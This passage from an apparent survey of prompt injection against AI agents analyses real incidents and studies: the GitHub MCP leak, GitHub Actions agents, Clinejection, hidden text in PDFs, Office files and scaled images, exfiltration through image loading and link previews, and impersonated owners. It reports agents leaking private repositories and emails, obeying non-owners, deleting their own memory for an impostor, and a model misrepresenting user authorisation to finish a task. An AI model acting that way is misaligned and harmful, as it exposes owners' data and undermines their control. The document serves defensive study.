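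MCP standardises how results are sent, but a single result can still contain text from several authors, as a web page can. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's largest revision, released on 28 July 2026, moved even more of the responsibility for security to developers and the systems they run.

Connectors that are each fairly safe can be dangerous together. Suppose a company's agent has one connector that reads a public feedback form, another that reads internal documents and a third that posts to a public support forum. Each poses little risk alone because the form contains no secrets, the documents contain no text from strangers, and the forum connector only posts. But the agent puts everything it reads into one input, so an instruction in the form could make it post a document's contents to the forum. Anyone approving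 a new connector therefore has to consider it alongside all the existing ones.

### The GitHub MCP case

A single connector can create the lethal trifecta. A GitHub account can hold both public and private repositories, which store a project's code and its history. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identified the trifecta in GitHub's MCP server, which could read those issues, read the owner's private repositories and publish proposed changes.

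Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the security company's researchers placed an issue containing instructions in a public repository for a simple game. The repository's owner then asked Claude Desktop, an app running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the researchers' issue, opened the owner's private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public project. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

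The owner's account permitted every tool call. By default, Claude Desktop asked the owner to approve each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The owner also had little reason to expect that a question about public bug reports would involve private files.

Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, lists the case among implementation bugs. Invariant Labs disagrees, and its reasoning is more convincing. GitHub's server correctly carried out the agent's requests, and another agent using the server could make the same mistake, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak without recognising the injection, but it would also prevent the agent from copying a fix between two projects at the owner's request.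 Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though a developer could write the same check.

In August, GitHub (2025) responded to the wider risk by scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common way of stealing credentials. It would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a relocation plan doesn't look like an access token.

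### Tool descriptions, skill files and memory

In the GitHub case, the hostile text arrived in the result of a trustworthy tool. A tool's description can also carry instructions. The model reads descriptions to choose between tools, so a hostile description can affect an agent that never calls that tool. It can also influence how the agent uses other connectors, because all the descriptions are in the same input. Securelist attributes such attacks to agents' default trust in tools' names and descriptions. Checking a description at installation does not fully protect the owner, because the server can send a different one later.

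Skill files are harder to treat as untrusted than retrieved documents, because the agent is supposed to follow them. A skill file might explain how to prepare a company's monthly accounts, for example. A harness could label a retrieved document as information with no authority, but a skill file with no authority would be useless. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to trust the file before the agent loads it. Downloading a skill is a poor substitute for that decision, because people may read only the title and summary before installing it. Many coding agents also read instruction files when they open a repository. Those files require the same decision, and any contributor may be able to change them.

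An agent can also write its own future instructions. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes a demonstration in which an injection on a web page made OpenClaw save the attacker's instructions in a file that it reloads later, then wait for further orders from the attacker's server. This is worse than the saved note in a chatbot's memory discussed earlier, because the agent consults the file specifically to find out what to do. Developers can reduce the risk by preventing the agent from editing its instruction files or by showing the owner each change, but an agent that can't edit these files is less able to adapt to its owner.

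### Agents that answer every new issue

In the GitHub MCP case, nothing happened until the owner asked about the issues. Many projects have removed that step by adding agents to workflows in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. A workflow is a scripted series of tasks that runs when something happens in a repository, and these agents label, summarise or answer new issues. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore both start the agent and write part of its input.

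Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a dangerous version of this arrangement that the security company Aikido found in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The workflow copied each issue's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent had access keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, a GitHub token that could change issues, and a tool for editing them. Aikido tested a private copy of the project with dummy keys. The agent followed instructions in an issue and wrote keys into that issue, where anyone could have read them if the project had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

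Google's developers had guarded against an older attack by passing the issue's text to the workflow in a way that kept the machine from running it directly as a command. But the model still read the text and could request a command of its own, so this did not protect against prompt injection.

The Claude Code and OpenAI Codex actions had safer defaults. They normally run only when the person who triggers them can already change the repository, but developers can turn this check off. Aikido found that when developers did so for Claude Code, an outsider who could start the workflow could almost always obtain a powerful GitHub token, even if the agent fetched the issue with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. The chatbot study showed that the tool role lowers the risk, but using that role didn't make this combination of permissions safe. Codex was vulnerable only if developers also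 chose a second unsafe setting.

Aikido reported that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, though it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. The company sells a scanner for such problems, so it benefits if they seem widespread. But SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported in April 2026 that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University, working independently of Aikido, had redirected three companies' agents in GitHub Actions, including Google's. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a test framework that runs real workflows in temporary repositories, whereas many earlier benchmarks only simulated the tool calls.

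An issue can give an agent false information as well as instructions. In the penetration test of a bug-fixing assistant described earlier, Eykholt and colleagues found that when an issue's error report disagreed with the code, the assistant often relied on the issue. An attacker could therefore use a false report to influence the assistant's proposed repair. The testers also bypassed the limits on the assistant's commands and reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. An owner who connects a private project to such a shared service depends on how well it separates its customers' data.

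A more recent case combined the automatic trigger with the leak between public and private repositories. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, lets teams describe automated tasks for an agent in plain language. *GitLost*, published by Levi on 6 July, describes how Noma Security opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent read a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the request.

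The Next Web's *GitLost* reported the researchers' view that the flaw has no fix in code, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration. Both are partly right. No patch can make the model immune to injection, but the workflow's developer had let it both read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post publicly. Withholding either permission would have prevented this leak.

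### Injected instructions and hostile code

An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, shows how injected text can lead to an attack that needs no model. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added a Claude-based workflow on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow could not change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the workflow that published releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files and steal the publishing credentials.

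Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes Khan's several further attempts to reach the company before he made the problem public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw without asking for it.

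OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the release, but the thief could have installed any other software the same way. Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a recorded workflow. It is uncertain whether the thief got the token through prompt injection. Khan found signs of tampering with the stored files from late January and calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the thief used it.

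A package can include a script that runs during installation, whether or not a model reads it. The people who installed the altered version were therefore not victims of prompt injection, whatever had happened earlier, and a model that resisted every injection would not have protected them.

Several attacks on users of AI tools consist entirely of hostile code. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported on 3 December that the security company Apiiro had found MCP servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency traders. Once a user downloaded one and connected it to an agent, it launched malware before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve that call would have been too late. The malware replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900, though Apiiro did not establish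 how much of that came from victims.

Hostile code can also run when the agent uses the connector normally. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes a copy of the MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service. Its publisher had added one line that sent a hidden copy of each email to the publisher's own server when the agent sent the email its owner wanted.

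Attackers can also use skill files as bait for malware. Island's *AgentBaiting* counted more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers and delivered a program that steals passwords and active logins. The wave peaked in April 2026. The name refers to agents that look for new skills themselves and may find one of these repositories without a person choosing it.

Some attacks use both methods. In Khan's test on a copy of Cline's repository, the agent followed instructions in an issue and installed a package, whose code then ran before the model could inspect it. A useful way to classify an attack is to ask whether it would have failed if the model had ignored the attacker's text. Khan's would have, so it began with an injection. The fake trading tools would have run anyway, and the defenses against them are the usual ones for untrusted software: checking who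 published it, reviewing the code and running it in a sandbox with few permissions.

Some benchmarks count injected instructions and hostile code in one success rate, which can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 70 injections, of which 10% succeed, and 30 hostile packages that always run once the test installs them. The overall success rate would be 37%. Even with a model that ignored every injection, it would be 30%.

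## Formatting, attachments and automatic link loading

Reading a document before giving it to an agent helps only if the owner and the model see the same content, and often they don't. The owner's software displays the page, while the agent's harness usually extracts text from the underlying file, and the two programs can produce different content from the same file.

### Text that only the model reads

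Web pages, emails and documents can contain hidden text. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, describes text that is transparent, matches the colour of its background, sits behind an image or lies beyond the edge of the page. Other text was never meant for display, such as comments in a page's code, a file's metadata and the alternative text that describes an image to blind readers. Many tools that convert these sources to plain text keep the words and discard the styling, so a hidden sentence looks the same to the model as a visible one.

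Khodayari and colleagues found that visitors could not see about 87% of the 15,387 injections in their web study. Among those placed in ordinary page elements and still online in January 2026, 236 were visible and 2,703 were not. Their definition of hidden text includes text whose contrast with its background is below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, so it counts some text that people can read. This doesn't affect the 70% of injections that were in places browsers never display.

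Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations from public archives and hidden text in 7% of 1,000 Word documents. Deleting everything hidden would also remove useful content, such as the only written description of a chart.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape, such as some that control how neighbouring letters join. An attacker can use such characters to write a message that takes up no space on the screen. Because the message consists of characters rather than styling, it can survive copying, pasting and conversion to plain text.

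In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint that the text was there, the models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but still had no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the type of character. The rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations, but only when the model could run code and its system prompt revealed that certain characters contained a hidden instruction.

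Someone who controls only an email or a web page normally can't change the system prompt, so the low figures are more relevant to ordinary indirect injection. Those figures may not apply to newer models, which could be better at noticing and decoding such text without help.

Graves warns against removing all invisible characters from the model's input, because some Indian scripts and many emojis need them. Filtering out only the patterns that can carry messages does less damage. Even a narrow filter can cause minor problems, as Microsoft's trouble with flag emojis showed.

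### PDFs

A PDF file stores the shapes of its letters separately from the information about which letters they are. This lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts, but the standard doesn't require the shapes and the information to match. The problem is older than language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites earlier work on PDFs that showed people one text and gave online services another.

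Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 ways in which the extracted text can differ from the page. They sorted these gaps into four families:

- The file declares different text for words that are visible on the page.
- The file contains text that the page doesn't show.
- The file stores visible text in a different order from the one a person would read.
- The file has incomplete or unusual font information, so extraction programs guess different letters.

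To test the gaps, Liu and Ming made files in which the extracted text contained a false claim or answer, then questioned seven commercial services about the files through their APIs in March 2026. Each service repeated the false version for 12 to 21 of the 25 gaps. They counted a gap if it worked at least once in ten attempts, though most of those counted worked at least eight times. When they removed the gaps from the files, none of the 1,260 control runs produced the false version.

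The software that reads the file appears to affect exposure more than the model does. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 gaps through its API but to none in Google's web chat, even when Liu and Ming lengthened the files to 80 pages. At 120 pages, the web chat was exposed to 21. Liu and Ming infer that the web chat reads pictures of the pages in shorter documents and extracts the text from longer ones, probably to save money. Li estimates that reading the pictures costs about a hundred times as much as extracting text. The web chat gave users no sign of the change, so a company that tested it with a short file would have overestimated its protection for long contracts.

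Filters for hidden text solve only part of the problem. One PDF extractor in the study, OpenDataLoader, advertises such a filter but still passed on altered text for 11 of the 25 gaps. Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for the file structures behind the gaps. It flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers for their font information alone, so it is better suited to choosing files to examine than to blocking them.

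### Office files

A spreadsheet cell can also store one value and display another. In Li's example, a budget cell contains 1,000,000 but its format displays amounts in thousands. A manager who opens the file sees $1,000, while most extraction programs give the model 1,000,000.

Li examined ten extraction programs and found 31 types of content that at least one of them handled differently than Office applications do. For 19 types, a program passed on text that a person wouldn't see. For the other 12, a program left out visible text, such as a footer giving the maximum safe pressure for a pump. Programs can also read the text boxes on a slide in the wrong order, which in one test made it appear that the wrong party to a contract had to compensate the other.

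In October 2026, Li tested eight products on five misleading scenarios, running each scenario ten times per product. The products gave the misleading answer without warning in 64% of the 400 trials.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini: 100% | Antigravity: 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude: 80% | Claude Code: 24% |
| Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot: 80% | GitHub Copilot CLI: 86% |
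| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 40% | Codex: 82% |

Claude Code and Antigravity usually unpacked the files and inspected their parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Li asked the chat assistants only for a summary but gave the coding agents tasks specific to each file. Li also used few documents per scenario, so ten trials mostly measure how consistently a product handles the same trick.

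Neither Li's files nor Liu and Ming's contained instructions to the model, so they were not prompt injections. But Liu and Ming point out that an injection could enter through the same gaps. A detector that looks for instructions would miss a false budget figure.

Li's defence, Prism, uses the file's formatting rules to work out what a person would see, and gives the model only that. Li tested it on 28 further documents with three models. With ordinary extraction, all 84 answers were wrong in the way the attacker wanted, and with Prism none were. These documents used only types of trick that Prism was designed to handle. In a separate test, very small text got past its quick check.

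The quick check takes about half a millisecond per document. Content whose position depends on the page layout needs a slower check, which renders the document with two different programs and takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations need the slower check. Prism also flagged five of 193 harmless files, some of which did contain text outside the visible slide.

### Images and sound

Many AI products shrink large images before the model receives them. Shrinking combines many pixels into fewer, so an attacker can design an image in which words appear only in the smaller version. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) demonstrated this on Gemini CLI. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and the model received a shrunken copy containing instructions. The agent then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's address.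 It used a connector to Zapier, an automation service, and the connector's default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user.

The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and the Genspark agent. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image, so a user who checked it would not have seen the version the model received. Trail of Bits' disclosure records no response or fix from Google or Genspark.

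Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product has to alter an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. It should also ask for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. That step would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar leak even if they saw nothing odd about the image.

General image processing seems to offer little protection. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested images whose meaning changes with their size. Attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time after various kinds of processing. A purpose-built detector rejected 40% of the attacks, but this rate fell to 27.5% after the attacker trained against it.

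Extracting the text from an image worked better in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of instructions placed in images. A separate model first copied out all the text, and the main model then received that text along with the image and the user's request. The best version of this defence reduced attack success rates on three models from 47%, 47% and 85% to 21%, 6% and 5%. It adds a model call for every image.

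A person who listens to a recording before uploading it may miss an instruction hidden in it, just as a person who looks at an image may. If the harness turns the recording into a transcript, the user can at least read what the model received, but some models process sound directly. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes attacks that mix instructions into ordinary speech so that people hear only harmless noise. The summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), also names audio conversion as a possible route for injection.

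### How displaying a reply can leak data

Many chat windows automatically load the images in a model's reply, and EchoLeak relied on this. If an injection makes the model add private data to the web address of an image on the attacker's server, the data reaches that server as soon as the reply appears.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes OpenAI's first checks on image addresses, which the company added in December 2023 but left out of its Mac and iPhone apps. The same reply could therefore give an attacker different results depending on which app displayed it.

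Developers can block outside images or allow them only from approved sites, but lists of approved sites have failed in unexpected ways. Willison (2026) traces the Superhuman leak to a rule that allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data from a web address, so a request for an "image" sent the user's mail to the attacker. Salesforce's list for its AgentForce assistant included an expired domain, which researchers registered. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent could produce.

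### ChatGPhish

OpenAI uses a stricter rule than a list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the company's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT warns the user or tells the agent to try another site. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's private data.

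In May 2026, Permiso, which had found the false alerts in Copilot summaries, reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes adding instructions to web pages, then using a shortcut in the Firefox browser to have ChatGPT summarise the pages. ChatGPT produced a normal summary followed by a false account alert with a working link. In another test, the alert contained a QR code. Scanning the code opens the link on the user's phone, where any link protection on their computer doesn't apply.

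ChatGPT also loaded outside images automatically. Each request could give the image's server the user's IP address, browser details and the time of the reply. This could confirm that a particular person had summarised a particular page, but Permiso did not show that the requests leaked the conversation. The false alert seems more dangerous, because it could lead someone to enter their password on an attacker's site.

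Permiso reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which the programme marked first as "not applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso followed up on 7 May and published its findings on 29 May. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* noted that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the flaw by then.

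OpenAI's link check may have worked as intended. It is meant to stop private data from leaking through a web address, and OpenAI says it does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. An attacker's image can have an address that is the same for every visitor and contains no private data. Permiso does not report whether the addresses it used had already been found by OpenAI's crawler, so it is uncertain why the images loaded.

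Andi Ahmeti of Permiso said in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the flaw was "not fundamentally a model problem". The display did make it worse, since ChatGPT could have shown the link as plain text or labelled it as coming from the page. But the false alert would not have appeared if the model had ignored the page's instructions.

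### Link previews in messaging apps

An agent's reply may be displayed in an app with different rules from the product that wrote it. Slack, Telegram and similar apps often fetch a linked page to show its title and a picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows how this can leak data. As in the Slack AI case, an injection makes the agent write a link containing private information. Here, though, the app sends that information to the attacker's server when it builds the preview, before anyone clicks. The link can contain any information the agent has about its owner, whereas the image requests in ChatGPhish revealed details about the user's browser.

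PromptArmor found that OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default, though owners could turn link previews off. The company also invited people to test their own agents. According to Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, these tests found insecure previews most often in Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio, while Claude in Slack and OpenClaw on WhatsApp seemed less vulnerable. Volunteers chose what to test, so a combination of app and agent may have a high count partly because many people tried it.

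The risk was known before OpenClaw existed. Willison (2024) passed on Rehberger's advice that developers can turn off link previews for each message their app posts to Slack. Previews can also bring injections in, since Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the page metadata that messaging apps use to build previews.

The table compares documented behaviour at particular dates, and some of these products may have changed since.

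| Product and date | What it loaded | Fix or available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, early 2023 | Outside images in replies | Microsoft blocked them in May 2023 |
| Slack, August 2024 | Previews of links posted by apps | Developers can turn previews off for each message |
| OpenClaw on Telegram, February 2026 | Link previews by default | Owners can turn previews off |
| ChatGPT, May 2026 | Outside images in summaries of web pages | No fix apparent when Permiso published |
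| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Outside images in emails the agent sent to its own user without approval | Willison mentions no fix |
| Claude's web fetch tool, July 2026 | Links found inside pages it had already fetched | Anthropic removed this ability |

### What link checks and rendering leave open

The last row of the table concerns a flaw in a rule limiting which addresses Claude could fetch. Claude could fetch only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched, so it could not build a new address containing private data. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got around this with a site full of links. By choosing which links to follow, Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already identified the problem internally, fixed it by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.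 The fix also makes the tool less useful for ordinary research, where one page often leads to the next.

Rehberger thinks that OpenAI's check has a similar limit, because an attacker could use a set of addresses that the crawler already knows. This would leak information slowly, but it could still reveal a short password or a yes-or-no answer. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session, and warns that developers can forget to apply a good check to a new feature.

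When OpenAI's check asks the user to confirm a request, it shows the information the product would send, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. OpenAI applies the same check to page visits in its Atlas browser. A person can judge a request more easily by seeing the private data than by seeing only a long web address.

None of these controls stops an injection from changing the answer itself. Matching what the model sees to what the person sees doesn't either, because visible text can also carry an injection. In one ChatGPhish test, Permiso put the instructions in the ordinary text of a project's description on GitHub. The user could have found them by reading to the end, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the full text.

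## Who is speaking and who may give orders

An agent can receive a message exactly as its sender wrote it and still be wrong to act on it. The sender may not be the person the message names (a problem of identity), may have no right to ask for this particular action (authority), or may have been talking to somebody else (address). Suppose a request to send out a contract appears in a team's Slack channel under the sales manager's name. An impostor could have written it, the manager might need a lawyer's approval to release a contract, or the manager might have been asking a colleague.

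Software often checks only one of identity, authority and address, and assumes the others. An allow-list checks identity, but if everyone on the list can use every tool, the software hasn't checked authority. A mention rule checks only whether a message is addressed to the system.

### What a channel reveals about the sender

Senders often choose the name shown beside their messages. Gruber (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT group chats, where participants set their own name, username and photo, and anyone in the group can share the invitation link. OpenAI keeps each user's personal memory out of these chats, so an unexpected participant can't use the chatbot to learn what it has stored about someone else.

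Other evidence is harder to fake, but each kind has a gap:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Display name or photo | What the sender wants people to see | Who the sender is |
| Account number, such as a Discord user ID | Which account sent the message | Whether someone else has taken over the account |
| Email authentication | Which domain sent the message | Which person at that domain wrote it |
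| API key | Which customer's program made the request | Which of that program's users typed the text |
| A voice | That somebody near the microphone is speaking | Who it is, unless the software recognises speakers |

None of this evidence establishes authority. A valid account number can belong to an intern or a chief executive, so the harness needs a separate record of what each may request.

The harness may also have better evidence of who is speaking than it gives the model. For example, it can read an account number from the chat platform but pass on only a name written in front of the message. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that none of the model interfaces they tested had separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages under the single user role and mark each speaker's name in the text. They tried three ways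 of marking the names, and the models controlled access to private information about equally well with each. Changing the label format therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem while the model still receives everyone's words under one role.

### A changed name on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) shows what can happen when an agent has to judge identity for itself. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, talked to people on Discord, and could run commands without restrictions on its tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

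One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for private information about other people. Ash refused and told the researcher to ask its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's Discord user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was the same as before.

Still using the false name, the researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash. The model's input no longer included the earlier conversation, and this time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, Ash prepared to shut down the system, deleted the files that stored its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

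The success in the original channel depended on Ash having seen the account under its previous name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. This would help on Discord, but the model would still have to make the comparison every time. A harness can compare the two IDs in ordinary code before the model runs, so a persuasive message can't change the result.

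After the two weeks, another researcher impersonated the owner in the same way and got Ash to spread a false accusation about a named person. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and recipients were asking about the message within minutes, so the harm had already spread well beyond the owner. However, several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the study was meant to find possible failures rather than measure how often they happen.

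The agents sometimes rejected an impostor for a poor reason. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused, but they then asked the Discord account whether it was genuine, and a thief would also have said yes. If the story had been true, the agents would have kept obeying the thief, and the real owner would have had no way to regain their trust. Recovering from a stolen account requires evidence from a source the thief doesn't control, which the owner and the harness's developer would have to arrange in advance.

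### When a familiar name is treated as proof

An email agent may have no account number to check, but it can compare a sender's name with names in its owner's files. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of injections against workplace agents, tested how much a matching name matters. The researchers planted five traceable pieces of fake data in each of eight cases where an injection tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 leak information. The agent leaked all 40 items when the workspace identified colleagues by name and those names matched the senders of the hostile emails. It leaked 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the hostile instructions unchanged.

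Wei and colleagues conclude that "identity verification" is a main part of how the agent decides whom to trust. "Familiarity" seems a better word, because anyone can put a colleague's name on an email. The result comes from one model in one kind of workplace, and items in the same case are likely to leak together, so the real sample size is closer to eight than to 40.

Removing names from an owner's files would be an awkward defence, because an agent needs to identify people to be useful at work. The harness could instead label each message to show whether it passed authentication and came from an address already on record. Messages from hijacked accounts could still pass both checks, and the label would not establish what the sender may ask for.

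In the benchmark's finance cases, an email that appeared to come from the company's treasurer got the agent to leak information, but one that appeared to come from the chief financial officer, who ranks higher, did not. Wei and colleagues think the agent judged whether a person in that job would plausibly make that request, and gave less weight to seniority. A single comparison can't establish a general rule, but this one suggests that an owner who watches only for messages from impersonated executives could miss more convincing ones. An agent can reasonably consider plausibility among honest colleagues, but this can't replace a record of who may receive the data.

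### Obeying people who are not the owner

In many of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, nobody had to pretend to be the owner. People without any authority over Doug and Mira asked them to list and move files, run commands and transfer data, and the agents did most of what they asked. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, followed by the full text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out its owner's Social Security number but handed over an email that contained it, along with a bank account number. (The owner's details were invented for the test.)

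Jarvis had apparently recognised that the number was sensitive without working out whether the person was allowed to access the mailbox. A check on authority would have come earlier and been simpler, because this person was not allowed to read any of the owner's email.

The agents Doug and Mira had the same owner and used the same model, yet Doug refused one researcher's request to move a file and Mira agreed. They later compared notes on Discord, and Mira adopted Doug's more cautious approach. That was a good outcome, but until then the owner's protection had depended on which agent the researcher asked.

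Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. In one case, a researcher with a genuine complaint about privacy pressed Ash into deleting parts of its memory and agreeing to leave the Discord server. When Chris told Ash that it owned the server, Ash agreed at once to stay. The owner's authority took effect only after the owner noticed the problem and stepped in.

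Helping a non-owner is not always a failure, and the researchers had told their agents to introduce themselves to people in the lab and had given them unusually broad permissions. The agents also refused requests to forge an email sender, alter stored messages and spread hostile instructions to other agents, so the cases don't show that models always obey strangers. One agent rejected more than a dozen attempts to pass off text as an administrator's override. A model can apparently learn to distrust explicit claims of special authority and still give too much help to someone who makes an ordinary request.

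An agent can also take orders from a document it accepted earlier and never rechecked. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added instructions for Ash. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and shared the link with another agent unprompted. Checking the researcher's identity at the start would not have been enough, because the harm came from later edits that Ash treated as rules it had already accepted.

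### What developers tell models about third parties

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that should prevent some of these failures. Under OpenAI's rules, tool results and quoted text in any message have no authority of their own, so a stranger's email does not gain the user's authority when the user quotes it. This rule goes back to the first Model Spec, from 2024, which the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes.

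In Claude's constitution, Anthropic uses the term "principals" for itself, the operators who build on its models, and users. Claude should give weight to the interests of other people in a conversation, but they are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account the fact that the email contains them and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

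These rules work best when one user deals with text from outsiders. They are harder to apply in a group, where the harness may give everyone the user role. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 version, notes that among instructions of the same rank, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. This suits a single user who changes their mind, but in a group that shares one role it could favour whoever spoke last, even if an earlier message came from the owner.

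Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give users partial authority, which standard message roles don't provide for. For example, the operator can tell Claude that one user is in charge of design and another controls the budget. But Claude can apply this arrangement only if it has reliable information about which user is speaking, and a published rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

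Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that models still struggle with claims of authorisation they can't verify. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same underlying model, Anthropic reported better resistance to indirect prompt injection than before, but the model accepted more unverifiable claims of authorisation than Mythos 5 did. Training can evidently improve one of these abilities without improving the other. The model can ignore an injection in a web page because the page has no authority, but a user who claims to have a manager's approval may be telling the truth, and the model often can't check.

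Anthropic also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of cases, the model misrepresented its user's authorisation or instructions, or got around restrictions in some other way, to finish a task. Even this low rate matters if a tool or another agent relies on the model's account of what the user approved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions. The model's belief about who approved an action would then not affect whether the action could run.

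### When several people have authority

Some agents now serve teams instead of individual owners. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, which puts one shared Claude in a company's Slack channels. Everyone in a channel may have the right to give the agent some instructions, so it has to handle conflicts between legitimate users as well as requests from outsiders.

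Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as choosing the action a that gives the largest value of

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F.

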